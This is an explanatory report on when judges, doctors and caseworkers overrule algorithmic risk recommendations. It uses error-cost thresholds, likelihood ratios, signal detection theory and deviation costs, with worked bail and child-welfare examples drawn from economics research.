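# When people overrule algorithmic recommendations and their error costs differ from the principal's

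## Who decides what when a person can overrule a machine's recommendation?

Courts, hospitals and public agencies use software that estimates a risk in an individual case and recommends what to do. The recommendation is often not binding, and a judge, doctor or caseworker makes the final decision. Economists and computer scientists who study this arrangement ask when the person will go against the recommendation, whether doing so improves the result, and how the organisation behind the software should respond. The answers depend largely on how serious each kind of mistake is, and for whom. For example, a judge may weigh needless detentions against releases that lead to new crimes differently than the public does.

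Bail hearings are a good example. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) reproduces a report of the kind that bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city received between 2016 and early 2020. On scales from 1 to 6, the report gives the defendant a 5 for the risk of missing a court date and a 4 for the risk of a new arrest. The software recommends release on condition that the defendant report to pretrial services in person. (It would have recommended detention if the score for a new arrest had been 6, whatever the other score.) The judge can follow the recommendation to release the defendant, or can set bail or order detention instead.

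A doctor faces the same kind of choice when software rates a patient as high-risk and so recommends a test. *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (Xu, 2024) gives another example, a child-welfare screener in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who sees a risk score for a report of maltreatment and decides whether the agency should investigate.

In all three cases, the *principal* is the party that designs the recommendation policy and whose losses the policy is meant to minimize, such as a court system, a hospital or a county. The term doesn't imply that the principal's view of the costs is morally right. The *decision maker*, whom economists call the agent, is the person who sees the recommendation and takes the final action. The *safe action* (detain, test, investigate) is best if the outcome would otherwise be bad, and the *risky action* (release,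 skip the test, leave the family alone) is best if the outcome would be good. Real judges have more than two options, since they can attach conditions or set bail, but the models reduce these to two. An *override* is a final action that differs from the one the machine recommended.

### The order of moves

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, set out the sequence in four steps:

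1. The principal fixes a recommendation policy, a rule that turns whatever the machine knows about a case into a recommendation. The simplest rule is a cutoff, the *recommendation threshold* $m$. The machine recommends the safe action when its estimate of the probability of a bad outcome lies above $m$.
2. A case arrives. The machine and the decision maker each receive a signal about it, and some facts, such as the defendant's record, reach both.
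3. The decision maker sees the recommendation, combines it with everything else in hand, and acts.
4. The outcome occurs, and both parties bear their losses.

The principal thus moves first, setting one rule for all cases, and cannot revise it when a particular defendant appears. The decision maker knows the rule and can work out what a recommendation implies about the case. Someone who does this correctly is a *Bayesian decision maker*, named after Bayes' rule for updating probabilities on new evidence. Assuming that people do this correctly is demanding, and McLaughlin and Spiess themselves list ways in which a real person might misread a recommendation.

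Why let the person act last at all? The usual reason is *private information*, which is whatever the decision maker knows about the case and the machine does not. A judge watches the defendant answer questions in court, while the software draws on a large database of past defendants, and neither has what the other has. McLaughlin and Spiess give a toy case that shows how much can ride on this. Suppose the machine and the judge each hold one number drawn at random between 0 and 1, and the outcome is bad exactly when the two numbers add up to 1 or more. A judge who sees only her own number, say 0.3, knows that the probability of a bad outcome is 0.3. Anyone who saw both numbers would know the outcome for certain. (Private information in real courts is a more mixed bag. Angelova and colleagues count under that heading anything the algorithm lacks, including facts that predict nothing.)

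The principal grants the power to overrule a recommendation and can limit it. Under Kentucky's pretrial release statute, as published by FindLaw, the court must consider the risk assessment and "shall order" release for an eligible defendant who poses a low risk. Under a protocol described on the Kentucky Court of Justice's *Pretrial Services* page, pretrial specialists may release certain people with low to moderate risk on their own authority, without a judge. In Allegheny County, reports with scores above certain thresholds go to investigation automatically, and the screener decides only the rest.

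### What each mistake costs

Giving a judge the final decision would be easy to defend if the judge reasoned well and assigned the same cost to each mistake as the public does. It is harder to defend when their costs differ. A *false alarm* is taking the safe action when the outcome would have been good, and a *miss* is taking the risky action when the outcome is bad. A false alarm costs the principal $c_F$ and the decision maker $k_F$, while a miss costs them $c_M$ and $k_M$, respectively. The numbers in the table are invented for illustration.

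| Final action | Outcome would be good | Outcome would be bad |
|---|---|---|
| Safe (detain) | False alarm. Principal: $c_F = 1$. Decision maker: $k_F = 1$ | No loss |
| Risky (release) | No loss | Miss. Principal: $c_M = 4$. Decision maker: $k_M = 9$ |

Let $p$ be the probability of a bad outcome, given everything known about the case. The safe action goes wrong only if the outcome would have been good, so the principal's expected loss from it is $(1-p)\,c_F$. The risky action goes wrong only if the outcome is bad, for an expected loss of $p\,c_M$. The principal is indifferent where the two are equal:

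$$p\,c_M = (1-p)\,c_F \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p^* = \frac{c_F}{c_F + c_M}.$$

This $p^*$ is the principal's *decision threshold*, the probability of a bad outcome above which it prefers the safe action. The same steps with the decision maker's costs give the decision maker's threshold, $q = k_F/(k_F+k_M)$.

The principal's costs of 1 and 4 give a threshold of 1/5, or 0.20, and the judge's costs of 1 and 9 give a threshold of 1/10, or 0.10. Below 0.10 both want release, and above 0.20 both want detention. Between the two thresholds, which Xu calls the *disagreement interval*, the judge wants detention and the principal wants release.

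If 100 defendants each have a 15 per cent chance of a bad outcome, detaining them all produces 85 false alarms on average, and releasing them all produces 15 misses. The principal counts each miss as 4 false alarms, so it prefers release, with a loss of 60 rather than 85. The judge counts each miss as 9, which makes the loss from release 135, so she detains them. They agree about every probability, and neither has made an error of reasoning. Her choice increases the principal's loss by 0.25 per defendant. For a defendant whose risk $p$ is between 0.10 and 0.20, the increase is $1-5p$, which falls from nearly 0.5 just above 0.10 to zero at 0.20.

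A judge's behaviour depends only on the ratio of the two error costs. A judge with costs of 10 for a false alarm and 90 for a miss acts the same as one with costs of 1 and 9. So does a judge who shares the public's cost of 4 for a miss but puts the cost of a false alarm at only 0.44. An observer who sees a threshold of 0.10 cannot tell whether the judge gives more weight to misses than the public does or less weight to false alarms.

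There is some reason to suspect the second. In August 2018, police arrested a man in Fayette County, Kentucky, on drug, gun and traffic charges. The judge set bail at $7,500, which the man could not pay, and he spent 83 days in jail before his trial. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) uses the case to introduce the idea that one kind of mistake is easier to observe than the other. If the judge had released him and he had failed to appear, the mistake would have been on record. Because he was jailed, nobody can find out whether he would have come to court. McLaughlin and Spiess make the same point about medicine and hiring: a needless test may annoy an insurer but rarely leads to a lawsuit, and a manager seldom learns how well a rejected applicant would have done.

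Blame also affects judges' decisions. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, finds that bail judges respond to lenient recommendations as if the recommendations reduced their liability for mistaken releases. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) describes judges under bureaucratic, legal and political pressure who use risk scores partly to manage their own legitimacy. This evidence makes it plausible that judges' error costs differ from the public's, but it doesn't measure the difference.

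The person's threshold can also be higher than the principal's. Xu imagines a social worker who investigates too little because each investigation takes effort. The table has no obvious place for this effort, since he spends it whether or not the investigation proves justified, but the formula can include it because only the difference between the two actions matters in each column. Suppose the social worker shares the principal's costs of 1 and 4 and also bears a cost of 1 for every investigation. Investigating is now worse than not investigating by 2 when the family is fine, and better by only 3 when the child is in danger. His effective costs are therefore 2 and 3, his threshold is 0.40, and the disagreement interval runs from 0.20 to 0.40. Within that interval, he leaves alone families whom the county would want him to visit.

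Different error costs lead to different choices only when the outcome is uncertain. In the toy case with two random numbers, someone who sees both knows the outcome, so any two people with the costs above would choose alike. A judge who sees only her own number remains uncertain. If she applied the principal's threshold of 0.20 to it, the principal's average loss would be 0.40 per case; with her own threshold of 0.10, it is 0.425. In this example, the missing information adds far more to the principal's loss than the judge's extra caution does. The balance would differ with other numbers, but the comparison shows why a principal may accept a decision maker whose error costs differ from its own.

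In McLaughlin and Spiess's main model, both parties have the same basic costs. They conflict because the decision maker also bears a *deviation cost*, an extra cost for an error made by going against the recommendation. The table above leaves out this cost.

### Different costs, wrong beliefs, too little effort

Many overrides are good. If the software recommends detention but the judge learns something in court that lowers the probability to 0.05, she releases the defendant, as the principal would have. A bad override is harder to interpret because it can have quite different causes.

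Suppose that all the available facts about a defendant put the probability of a bad outcome at 0.15. The software recommends release and the judge detains. One possibility is that she agrees with the 0.15 and detains because her threshold is 0.10. But she might instead share the principal's costs and have the probability wrong, believing it to be 0.30. Angelova and colleagues report behaviour that looks like this among the less skilled judges in their data, who became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which a different defendant, out on release, had picked up an arrest for a serious violent offence. (Even this example is not quite clean. A frightening case might also raise the blame that the judge expects for a miss, which would be a change in her costs.)

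Or she may not have read enough of the file. One worrying line, taken alone, might justify an estimate of 0.25, and she never read the pages that would have brought it down to 0.15. This differs from the social worker's reluctance, because he knows what the file says but finds the action itself hard to take, whereas she saved effort by not reading it all.

All of these appear in the court's records as the same detention, but they need different remedies. An exact and credible figure of 0.15 would correct the mistaken belief and make up for the skimmed file. It would not change the decision of a judge whose threshold is 0.10, because 0.15 is above that threshold.

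*Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) formally distinguishes beliefs from costs. A decision maker may have a different prior (the probabilities held before seeing the case) or may minimise a different loss function (the costs assigned to each error). This report is about differing costs. It discusses wrong beliefs and low effort for contrast, because anyone who attributes an override to the decision maker's incentives must first rule out these other explanations.

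### Delegation and persuasion

Economists studied this conflict long before anyone applied it to algorithms. In a *delegation* problem, which Xu traces to Bengt Holmström's work in the late 1970s, the agent knows more than the principal but wants something different, and the principal decides which actions the agent may choose from. In a *persuasion* problem, which Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow set out in 2011, the principal decides what information the agent receives and leaves the agent free to act on it.

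Kentucky's rule that the court "shall order" release for low-risk defendants restricts the judge's freedom to decide. A recommendation threshold instead controls the judge's information, because where the principal puts the cutoff determines what the judge can infer from the word "detain". *Persuasion Meets Delegation* (2019) points out that both tools involve the same trade-off. Giving the agent more freedom or more information makes better use of the available information but weakens the principal's control over a biased decision. The paper also proves that certain classes of the two problems are strategically equivalent.

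In Xu's model, the principal designs the algorithm's prediction and then decides, case by case, whether to act on it directly or hand the decision to the agent. The model rules out payments that depend on how the case turns out, so the principal can't change the agent's error costs and has to work around them.

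## When does a person overrule the machine, and how do error costs move that point?

To work around a decision maker's error costs, a principal must first know when that person will overrule a recommendation. The thresholds in the bail example, 0.20 for the principal and 0.10 for the judge, apply to the probability of a bad outcome after the judge has considered everything, including the recommendation, so they aren't enough to predict when she will overrule it. A more useful measure is how much contrary evidence she must find in the courtroom before she does.

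### The override rule

The *odds* of a bad outcome are its probability divided by the probability of a good one, so a risk of 20 per cent means odds of 1 to 4. Odds are convenient here because each piece of evidence multiplies them by its *likelihood ratio*. This ratio is how often the evidence appears in cases that would end badly divided by how often it appears in cases that would end well. If evasive answers in court were twice as common among defendants who later fail to appear, hearing them would double the odds. Evidence that is equally common in both groups has a ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged.

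The final odds are therefore a product of three terms:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\times L_R \times L_H$$

Here $p_0$ is the prior risk, before anyone has looked at the case, $L_R$ is the likelihood ratio of the recommendation, and $L_H$ is the likelihood ratio of the decision maker's private information. The decision maker prefers the safe action when $p$ is above her threshold, which happens exactly when the odds are above $k_F/k_M$. Rearranged, she takes the safe action when

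$$L_H > \frac{k_F}{k_M}\cdot\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}\cdot\frac{1}{L_R}$$

and the risky action otherwise. If the machine recommended the other action, she overrules it.

Suppose that 20 per cent of defendants would have a bad outcome if released, and that the machine recommends detention for 80 per cent of those defendants and 20 per cent of the rest. A recommendation to detain has a likelihood ratio of 80/20, or 4, and a recommendation to release has one of 20/80, or 1/4. Out of 1,000 defendants, the machine recommends detention for 320, of whom 160 would have a bad outcome, a risk of 50 per cent, or odds of 1 to 1. It recommends release for the other 680, of whom 40 would have a bad outcome, a risk of about 6 per cent, or odds of 1 to 16.

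Without other information, the judge and the principal would both always follow the machine, because 50 per cent is above both their thresholds and 6 per cent is below both. They disagree only when the judge learns something in court.

After a recommendation to detain, the odds stand at 1 to 1. The principal wants release once they fall below 1 to 4, so the private evidence must favour a good outcome by more than 4 to 1. The judge releases only once they fall below 1 to 9, so she needs more than 9 to 1. After a recommendation to release, the odds stand at 1 to 16. The principal wants detention if the private evidence favours a bad outcome by more than 4 to 1, which brings the odds above 1 to 4. The judge starts to detain at 1 to 9, and she gets there with evidence of 16/9, or about 1.8 to 1. (The principal's two figures are both 4 only because the prior risk in this example happens to equal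 its threshold.)

The multiplication is correct only if $L_H$ measures what the private information adds to the recommendation. A judge counts a defendant's record twice if she finds it alarming and treats it as additional evidence, when the software derived its recommendation from the same record.

Even when the product rule doesn't apply with a fixed $L_H$, the recommendation still replaces the person's single cutoff with two, one for each recommendation. The rule fails in a toy case from McLaughlin and Spiess, where two random numbers together determine the outcome, because in a bad case a low number on one side means a high number on the other. Suppose the machine recommends detention when its number is above 0.5. Someone with the principal's costs should detain if her own number is above 0.10 after a recommendation to detain, or above 0.60 after a recommendation to release. With the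 judge's costs, the cutoffs are 0.05 and 0.55. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that the best response has this two-cutoff form under fairly mild conditions: each side's information can be summarized by a single number, a higher number always means more risk, and the two numbers are independent given what both sides know.

### Too trusting and too distrustful at once

The judge's cost of a miss is 2.25 times the principal's, and this ratio shifts both of her standards of evidence. She requires 2.25 times as much evidence as the principal does to release someone against the machine's advice, but only 4/9 as much to detain someone against it.

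A fixed difference in error costs is enough to make a judge overrule recommendations to detain too rarely and recommendations to release too often, even though she draws the correct inference from every recommendation. A researcher who looked only at recommendations to detain would wrongly conclude that she hardly ever questions the software, and one who looked only at recommendations to release would wrongly conclude that she doesn't trust it.

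In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, Meyer distinguishes *compliance*, which is acting when an alarm sounds, from *reliance*, which is assuming all is well when it is silent. If we treat a recommendation to detain as the alarm, the judge's compliance is high and her reliance is low.

The social worker who finds investigations burdensome shows the reverse pattern. With his effective costs of 2 and 3, he investigates only when the odds of danger are above 2 to 3. If the prior risk and the machine's accuracy are the same as before, he needs evidence of only 1.5 to 1 that the family is fine to overrule a recommendation to investigate. To overrule a recommendation to leave a family alone, he needs evidence of nearly 11 to 1 that the child is in danger. He therefore looks sceptical of recommendations that create work for him and very trusting of those that save him work.

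Actual distrust of the machine has a different effect. A judge might share the principal's costs but give the recommendation too little weight, treating its likelihood ratios of 4 and 1/4 as if they were 2 and 1/2. She then needs only 2 to 1 evidence to overrule it in either direction, so she overrules both recommendations too readily. The signal-detection model in *Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes people in roughly this way, with a single bias toward accepting or rejecting whatever the AI advises. That bias can represent someone who distrusts the source, but not the earlier judge or the social worker, because their readiness to accept advice depends on what the advice is.

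### Sensitivity and response criterion

Engineers who study alarms use the same rule under the name *signal detection theory*. The theory dates from the 1940s and describes how someone decides from noisy evidence whether a signal is present. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, applied it to flight decks, power-plant control rooms and automated factories, where an alarm and a human operator monitor the same process. They treated the alarm and the operator as one detection system with two noisy, partly correlated channels.

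The theory describes a detector with two separate quantities. *Sensitivity*, written $d'$, is the ability to tell the two kinds of case apart. If a judge's impression of each defendant is a number, the numbers scatter around one average for defendants who would return to court if released and around a higher average for those who would not. If both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, $d'$ is the distance between the averages in standard deviations. At $d'=0$, the judge's impressions do not distinguish the groups at all. The *response criterion* is the strength of evidence at which the detector switches from one answer to the other. A judge's sensitivity does not determine whether the public would find the judge's criterion acceptable.

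The right-hand side of the inequality above is the judge's response criterion, expressed as a likelihood ratio. It depends on error costs and the prior risk, but not on her sensitivity. An alarm lowers the criterion, because she then needs less private evidence to justify acting, and silence raises it. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, show that the optimal ratio between the two criteria depends only on how informative the alarm is. In the bail example, the principal's criteria are 1/4 after a recommendation to detain and 4 after a recommendation to release. The judge's are 1/9 and 16/9. In both pairs the second number is 16 times the first. Meyer and Kuchar assume that the operator and the organisation have the same payoffs, but this particular result also holds when their payoffs differ, because the payoffs cancel when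 one criterion is divided by the other.

They also use the gap to measure trust, by dividing the actual gap by the correct one, both measured in logarithms. A ratio of 1 means the person gives the alarm the weight it deserves. The judge scores 1, and the distrustful judge from the previous example scores 0.5.

Override rates depend on both these standards and the quality of each person's private information. The table assumes that everyone has a sensitivity of 1, which is modest, and uses the same prior risk and machine as before.

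| Decision maker | Evidence needed to overrule "safe" | Evidence needed to overrule "risky" | Share of "safe" overruled | Share of "risky" overruled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone with the principal's costs | 4 to 1 | 4 to 1 | 11% | 4% |
| Judge, costs 1 and 9 | 9 to 1 | 1.8 to 1 | 2% | 16% |
| Social worker, costs 2 and 3 | 1.5 to 1 | 10.7 to 1 | 36% | 0.4% |
| Principal's costs, distrusts the machine | 2 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 27% | 13% |

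The judge and the distrustful decision maker overrule recommendations to release at nearly the same rate, 16 and 13 per cent, so those cases alone can't distinguish them. They overrule recommendations against release at 2 and 27 per cent, respectively.

### When the bias matters

The difference in error costs changes a decision only if the final probability falls in the disagreement interval, between 0.10 and 0.20. After a recommendation to detain, that happens when the judge's private evidence favors a good outcome by between 4 to 1 and 9 to 1. After a recommendation to release, it happens when her evidence favors a bad outcome by between 1.8 to 1 and 4 to 1. With a sensitivity of 1, about 110 of the 1,000 defendants fall in the interval, and the machine recommended release for 83 of them. Weak evidence is more common than strong evidence, so most of the harm from the judge's bias comes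 from the release recommendations that she overrules.

The amount of harm depends on how good the judge's private information is. The next table gives the principal's total loss for 1,000 defendants, first if the judge uses the principal's thresholds and then if she uses her own.

| Sensitivity of private information | Loss with the principal's threshold | Loss with the judge's threshold | Difference |
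|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 320 | 320 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 320 | 342 | 22 |
| 1 | 298 | 330 | 32 |
| 2 | 179 | 199 | 20 |
| 3 | 80 | 88 | 8 |

The bias is fairly harmless when the judge has strong private information, because that information usually pushes the probability well past both thresholds. The harm also disappears at the top of the table, where she knows nothing and follows the machine. It peaks in between, where she knows enough to sometimes overrule the machine but too little to do it well. At sensitivities of 0.5 and 1, the principal would lose less if she followed every recommendation, which would give a loss of 320.

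Part of the reason is that a person could add little to the machine in this example, which has a sensitivity of about 1.7. Adding a person with a sensitivity of 1 can raise the sensitivity of the pair to about 1.8 at best, by Meyer and Kuchar's approximation. They find that combining a person and an alarm helps most when the two are about equally good.

The zero in the first row depends on the machine being accurate enough to move the risk out of the disagreement interval. If the machine recommended detention for 60 per cent of bad cases and 40 per cent of good ones, a recommendation to release would leave the risk at about 14 per cent. The judge would then detain everyone, even without private information.

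Xu gives an exact condition for a simpler case, in which the private information is either favourable or unfavourable. Letting the agent decide strictly helps the principal if and only if the two resulting probabilities lie on opposite sides of the disagreement interval. Suppose the judge's private signal favours one outcome or the other by 5 to 1. After a recommendation to release, the final risk is either 24 per cent or 1 per cent. She detains at 24 per cent and releases at 1 per cent, as the principal would. After a recommendation to detain, the final risk is either 83 per cent or 17 per cent. She detains whatever her signal, although the principal would want release at 17 per cent. Letting her decide therefore helps the principal only after a recommendation to release.

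Xu also derives a rougher test: the distance between the two final probabilities must be greater than the length of the disagreement interval. This condition is necessary but not sufficient. After the recommendation to detain, the distance is 67 percentage points and the interval is 10 points, yet the judge's information goes unused.

The same reasoning covers software that shows a risk score instead of a recommendation. A score of 90 per cent means odds of 9 to 1. The principal would then want evidence of 36 to 1 before releasing, and the judge would want 81 to 1. But if her sensitivity is 1, only about one in a thousand of the defendants who would do well on release gives her evidence of even 36 to 1, so the two almost never act differently. At a score of 15 per cent, they disagree before the hearing begins, because the principal would release the defendant and the judge would detain him.

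### What a more accurate machine changes

Now suppose the county buys better software, which recommends detention for 95 per cent of bad cases and only 5 per cent of good ones. A recommendation to detain now has a likelihood ratio of 19 and raises the risk to 83 per cent, while a recommendation to release has a ratio of 1/19 and lowers it to about 1.3 per cent. The principal wants 19 to 1 evidence for an override in either direction. The judge wants about 43 to 1 to overrule "detain" and 8.4 to 1 to overrule "release".

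The factor between them is still 2.25 because neither party's costs have changed, but it now applies to amounts of evidence that the judge rarely sees. With a sensitivity of 1, she overrules about 0.5 per cent of recommendations to release, down from 16 per cent, and the extra loss from her bias falls from 32 per 1,000 defendants to a little over 1. Better software can therefore make a judge appear less biased even though her bias has not changed.

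All of this assumes that she notices how good the software is and adjusts. Laboratory evidence suggests that people adjust in the right direction but not far enough. Robinson and Sorkin proposed in 1985 that operators use one cutoff when an aid reports a signal and another when it doesn't. *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) cites earlier research in which people moved these cutoffs less than they should have. In an early experiment by J. D. Ingleby, which Meyer and Kuchar review, people listened for a sound with the help of a visual cue and mostly gave the cue too little weight. When the cue was highly accurate, they relied on it too much and paid less attention to the sound, although the sound alone was still the better guide. In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, Meyer found that students adjusted partly to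 how valid a warning was, but kept responding to invalid warnings, which contained no information, until the end of the experiment.

Overrides are also harder to interpret when a system makes one kind of error much more often than the other. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) had 30 students sort rectangles into "intact" and "defective" by length, with a red or green light as advice. The students' own sensitivity was 1 and the system's was 2.3. Accepting a defective item cost 2 points, rejecting an intact one cost 1, and a correct answer earned 1. In one condition the system's errors were balanced, with a red light for 87 per cent of defective items and 13 per cent of intact ones. In the other, the designers had tuned it to catch almost every defective item, so it gave a red light for 99.6 per cent of them but also for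 65 per cent of intact ones.

A green light from the tuned system is nearly conclusive evidence that an item is good, but a red light is only weak evidence that it is defective. Converted into odds, the best threshold for rejecting an item after a green light was evidence of about 100 to 1 that it was defective. The students rejected items at less than 2 to 1, on average. After a red light they were close to the best policy, accepting an item at about 1.1 to 1 when the best threshold was 1.5 to 1.

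The students overruled the reassuring recommendation far too readily and did roughly the right thing with the alarming one. Different costs can't explain this pattern, though it resembles the bail judge's, because the students' own payoffs defined the best policy. With the balanced system they overruled both lights too readily, at under 3 to 1 when about 7 to 1 was right. Douer and Meyer conclude that the students overestimated their own ability compared with the system's. The small error after the red light also fits this explanation, since the students were slightly too quick to overrule it, while a student who privately dreaded accepting a defective item would have been too slow. Lopsided overrides are therefore weak evidence of unusual costs unless one also knows how informative each recommendation was.

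A person's criterion can also shift when payoffs stay the same. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words. Some worked alone, some saw a recommendation from a simulated AI that was right 70 per cent of the time, and some could explore the evidence with the AI's help but saw no recommendation. The three interfaces that showed a recommendation lowered people's criterion by 0.19 to 0.34 standard deviations, so they accepted a theme on less evidence. Exploring without a recommendation had no significant effect on the criterion. Neither sensitivity nor overall accuracy differed significantly between any of the groups.

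Benk and Miller calculate the criterion from overall rates of hits and false alarms, combining cases where the AI answered yes with cases where it answered no. Their measure therefore doesn't show whether the two answers moved people in opposite directions, as the theory predicts. But the experiment shows that merely having recommendations can change how much evidence people require, even when the task and their accuracy stay about the same.

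## What happens when going against the machine carries a cost of its own?

A judge may lose much more from a mistaken release if the software recommended detention. If police arrest the defendant again, she has to explain why she overruled the software, whereas she could have pointed to a recommendation to release. Fixed error costs of 1 and 9 leave this out, because she loses 9 from a mistaken release whatever the software recommended. McLaughlin and Spiess build their main model on this difference. In it, a recommendation gives the decision maker information about the case and also changes her error costs. They call this *recommendation-dependent preferences*.

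### Two thresholds instead of one

The decision maker in the model has the same basic error costs as the principal, $c_F$ for a false alarm and $c_M$ for a miss. She bears an extra cost when she overrides the machine and is wrong. This extra cost is $\Delta_M$ for a miss after a recommendation of the safe action, and $\Delta_F$ for a false alarm after a recommendation of the risky one. She bears no extra cost for mistakes she makes by following the machine, and no cost at all for a correct override.

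After a "safe" recommendation, she is indifferent when $(1-p)\,c_F = p\,(c_M+\Delta_M)$. After a "risky" one, she is indifferent when $(1-p)(c_F+\Delta_F) = p\,c_M$. Solving each for $p$ gives her two thresholds:

$$p_{\text{safe}} = \frac{c_F}{c_F+c_M+\Delta_M}, \qquad p_{\text{risky}} = \frac{c_F+\Delta_F}{c_F+c_M+\Delta_F}.$$

A judge might share the principal's costs of 1 and 4 but face a $\Delta_M$ of 5 and no $\Delta_F$. Her threshold is then 1/10 after a recommendation to detain, so she acts like the overcautious judge. After a recommendation to release, it is still 1/5, and she acts like the principal.

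The table compares her with that overcautious judge, whose threshold is 0.10 in every case. It uses the prior risk and the first, less accurate machine from the earlier bail example, and both judges have a sensitivity of 1.

| Decision maker | Threshold after "detain" | Threshold after "release" | Share of "detain" overruled | Share of "release" overruled | Principal's loss per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
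| Principal's costs | 0.20 | 0.20 | 11% | 4% | 298 |
| Fixed costs of 1 and 9 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 2% | 16% | 330 |
| Principal's costs plus $\Delta_M = 5$ | 0.10 | 0.20 | 2% | 4% | 304 |

The two judges respond identically to recommendations to detain, so only their responses to recommendations to release distinguish them. The deviation cost also does much less harm here, adding 6 to the principal's loss, compared with 32 for the fixed bias. It changes the decision for about 27 defendants in 1,000, those whose final risk is between 0.10 and 0.20 after a recommendation to detain. The fixed bias also affects another 83 defendants in that range after a recommendation to release.

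A deviation cost can easily look like excessive trust in the machine. The judge with the deviation cost knows exactly how accurate the software is, yet she scores about 1.3 on Meyer and Kuchar's measure of trust, where 1 is the correct score.

In the model, an override carries an extra cost only if it turns out to be wrong. McLaughlin and Spiess also consider a cost $d$ that falls on every override, right or wrong, for example if each one required a long written justification. The threshold after a "safe" recommendation becomes $(c_F-d)/(c_F+c_M)$, so a cost of 0.5 would lower the judge's threshold to 0.10. If the cost were above 1, she would never release anyone against a recommendation to detain, even if she were certain that the defendant would come back to court, whereas with a cost that depends on error she would always overrule the machine when certain it was wrong.

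Software that shows only a risk score can also create deviation costs if a doctor reads a high score as advice to order a test. In one version of the model, the extra cost of a miss grows in proportion to the score. If that extra cost is 5 at a score of 100 per cent, it is 4 at a score of 80 per cent, which puts the threshold at 0.11. At a score of 20 per cent, it is 1 and the threshold is 0.17.

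### Can a recommendation be worse than none?

McLaughlin and Spiess prove in their Proposition 1 that adherence to each recommendation never falls as the corresponding deviation cost rises. This is because, if the principal's policy stays fixed, deviation costs change only the decision maker's thresholds, not the probabilities she arrives at. As the costs rise, each threshold moves in the direction that makes following the recommendation more attractive.

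Under the proposition, mistaken overrides also disappear as both costs grow without limit. A judge who releases against a recommendation to detain only when the risk is 0.10 or less will be wrong in at most 10 per cent of those releases. If $\Delta_M$ rises from 5 to 95, her threshold falls to 0.01 and at most 1 per cent of those releases will be wrong. She achieves this by overruling the machine only when she is nearly sure, so she makes no use of information that leaves her less certain.

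In Proposition 2, the principal's expected loss rises or stays the same as either deviation cost increases, because each increase adds cases in which the decision maker follows the machine even though her own information, correctly combined with the recommendation, favours the other action. For some combinations of costs and information, every possible recommendation policy is worse for the principal than giving none.

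A recommendation can't make the principal worse off on average if the decision maker is Bayesian and has the principal's costs and no others, though individual cases can still go wrong. She could always ignore the recommendation and decide as she would have without it. She decides differently only when the new choice has a lower expected loss given what she has learned, and her expected loss is also the principal's. Deviation costs break this argument because she can no longer ignore the recommendation without consequence. For example, once the software has recommended detention, a mistaken release costs the judge more than it would have without the software.

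In the bail example, suppose the judge has much better private information, with a sensitivity of 2, and the principal's costs are unchanged. If she decides alone, the principal's loss is 254 per 1,000 defendants. With the recommendation and no deviation costs, the loss falls to 179. As both deviation costs rise, she overrules less often, and in the limit she follows every recommendation, for a loss of 320. The recommendation becomes worse than none once either kind of mistake feels about nine times as costly as usual when she makes it against the machine's advice.

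If the judge's sensitivity is only 1, no deviation cost could have this effect. Deciding without the machine, that judge would cause a loss of 494, so the principal is better off even if the judge follows the machine blindly. The danger is greatest when a knowledgeable person receives advice from a mediocre machine and has strong reasons to fear contradicting it.

(Alignment matters for the guarantee too. Suppose an overcautious judge with a threshold of 0.10 and no private information sees defendants with an average risk of 8 per cent. Without software she releases them all, as the principal wants. A weak recommendation that picks out some of them as 15 per cent risks would make her detain those, and the principal would lose by having informed her.)

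### When extra adherence helps

McLaughlin and Spiess add the caveat that recommendation dependence may improve decisions if the decision maker's basic costs already differ from the designer's, because it pushes her toward the action the designer prefers. But it also makes her choices reflect less of what she knows.

For the judge with fixed costs of 1 and 9, an extra cost of 1.25 for a false alarm against a recommendation to release would raise her threshold after that recommendation to 2.25/11.25, or 0.20, the same as the principal's. Her threshold after a recommendation to detain would stay at 0.10, and the principal's loss would fall from 330 to 304. This modest extra cost would thus remove most of the harm from her bias. If it were higher than 1.25, she would start to release people whom the principal would detain.

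A deviation cost on the other side makes the same judge worse. If a $\Delta_M$ of 5 is added to her own cost of 9, her threshold after a recommendation to detain drops to 1/15, or about 0.07.

The social worker who finds investigations burdensome has effective costs of 2 for an unnecessary investigation and 3 for leaving a child in danger, so his threshold is 0.40. If he expects an extra cost of 5 for leaving a child in danger after a recommendation to investigate, his threshold after that recommendation falls to 2/10, the county's 0.20. Fear of blame for a miss therefore offsets his reluctance to investigate, but it makes the problem worse when a worker is already too cautious.

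So it matters a lot which deviation cost an institution tends to produce. McLaughlin and Spiess expect it to be mostly $\Delta_M$, because needless caution rarely comes to light. If they are right, courts create very little of the cost that would help with an overcautious judge.

### Where deviation costs come from

Bad outcomes lead to audits, lawsuits and awkward questions, and whoever investigates can compare the decision with the recommendation on file. A doctor who has harmed a patient avoids malpractice liability by showing that the treatment followed accepted medical practice. McLaughlin and Spiess argue that such a doctor will face more scrutiny after departing from an algorithmic standard than after following it. A hiring manager whose new employee performs badly can defend the hire more easily if every assessment was favourable than if the result of a pre-employment test was against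 it.

Judges are a less obvious case, because their formal evaluators assess the reasoning in written opinions and are not supposed to consider how a case turned out. But evaluators often know the outcome, and they may find the reasoning for an override less convincing if it ended badly, even if they try not to. Albright's study of bail judges fits this account, since its results suggest that recommendations change the consequences judges face for certain decisions.

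Deviation costs can also arise when no one else is watching. McLaughlin and Spiess derive them from *loss aversion*, the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size, a central part of Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory. They measure losses and gains against the result that the recommended action would have produced. They then multiply losses by $\lambda$, which is greater than 1, and leave gains unchanged.

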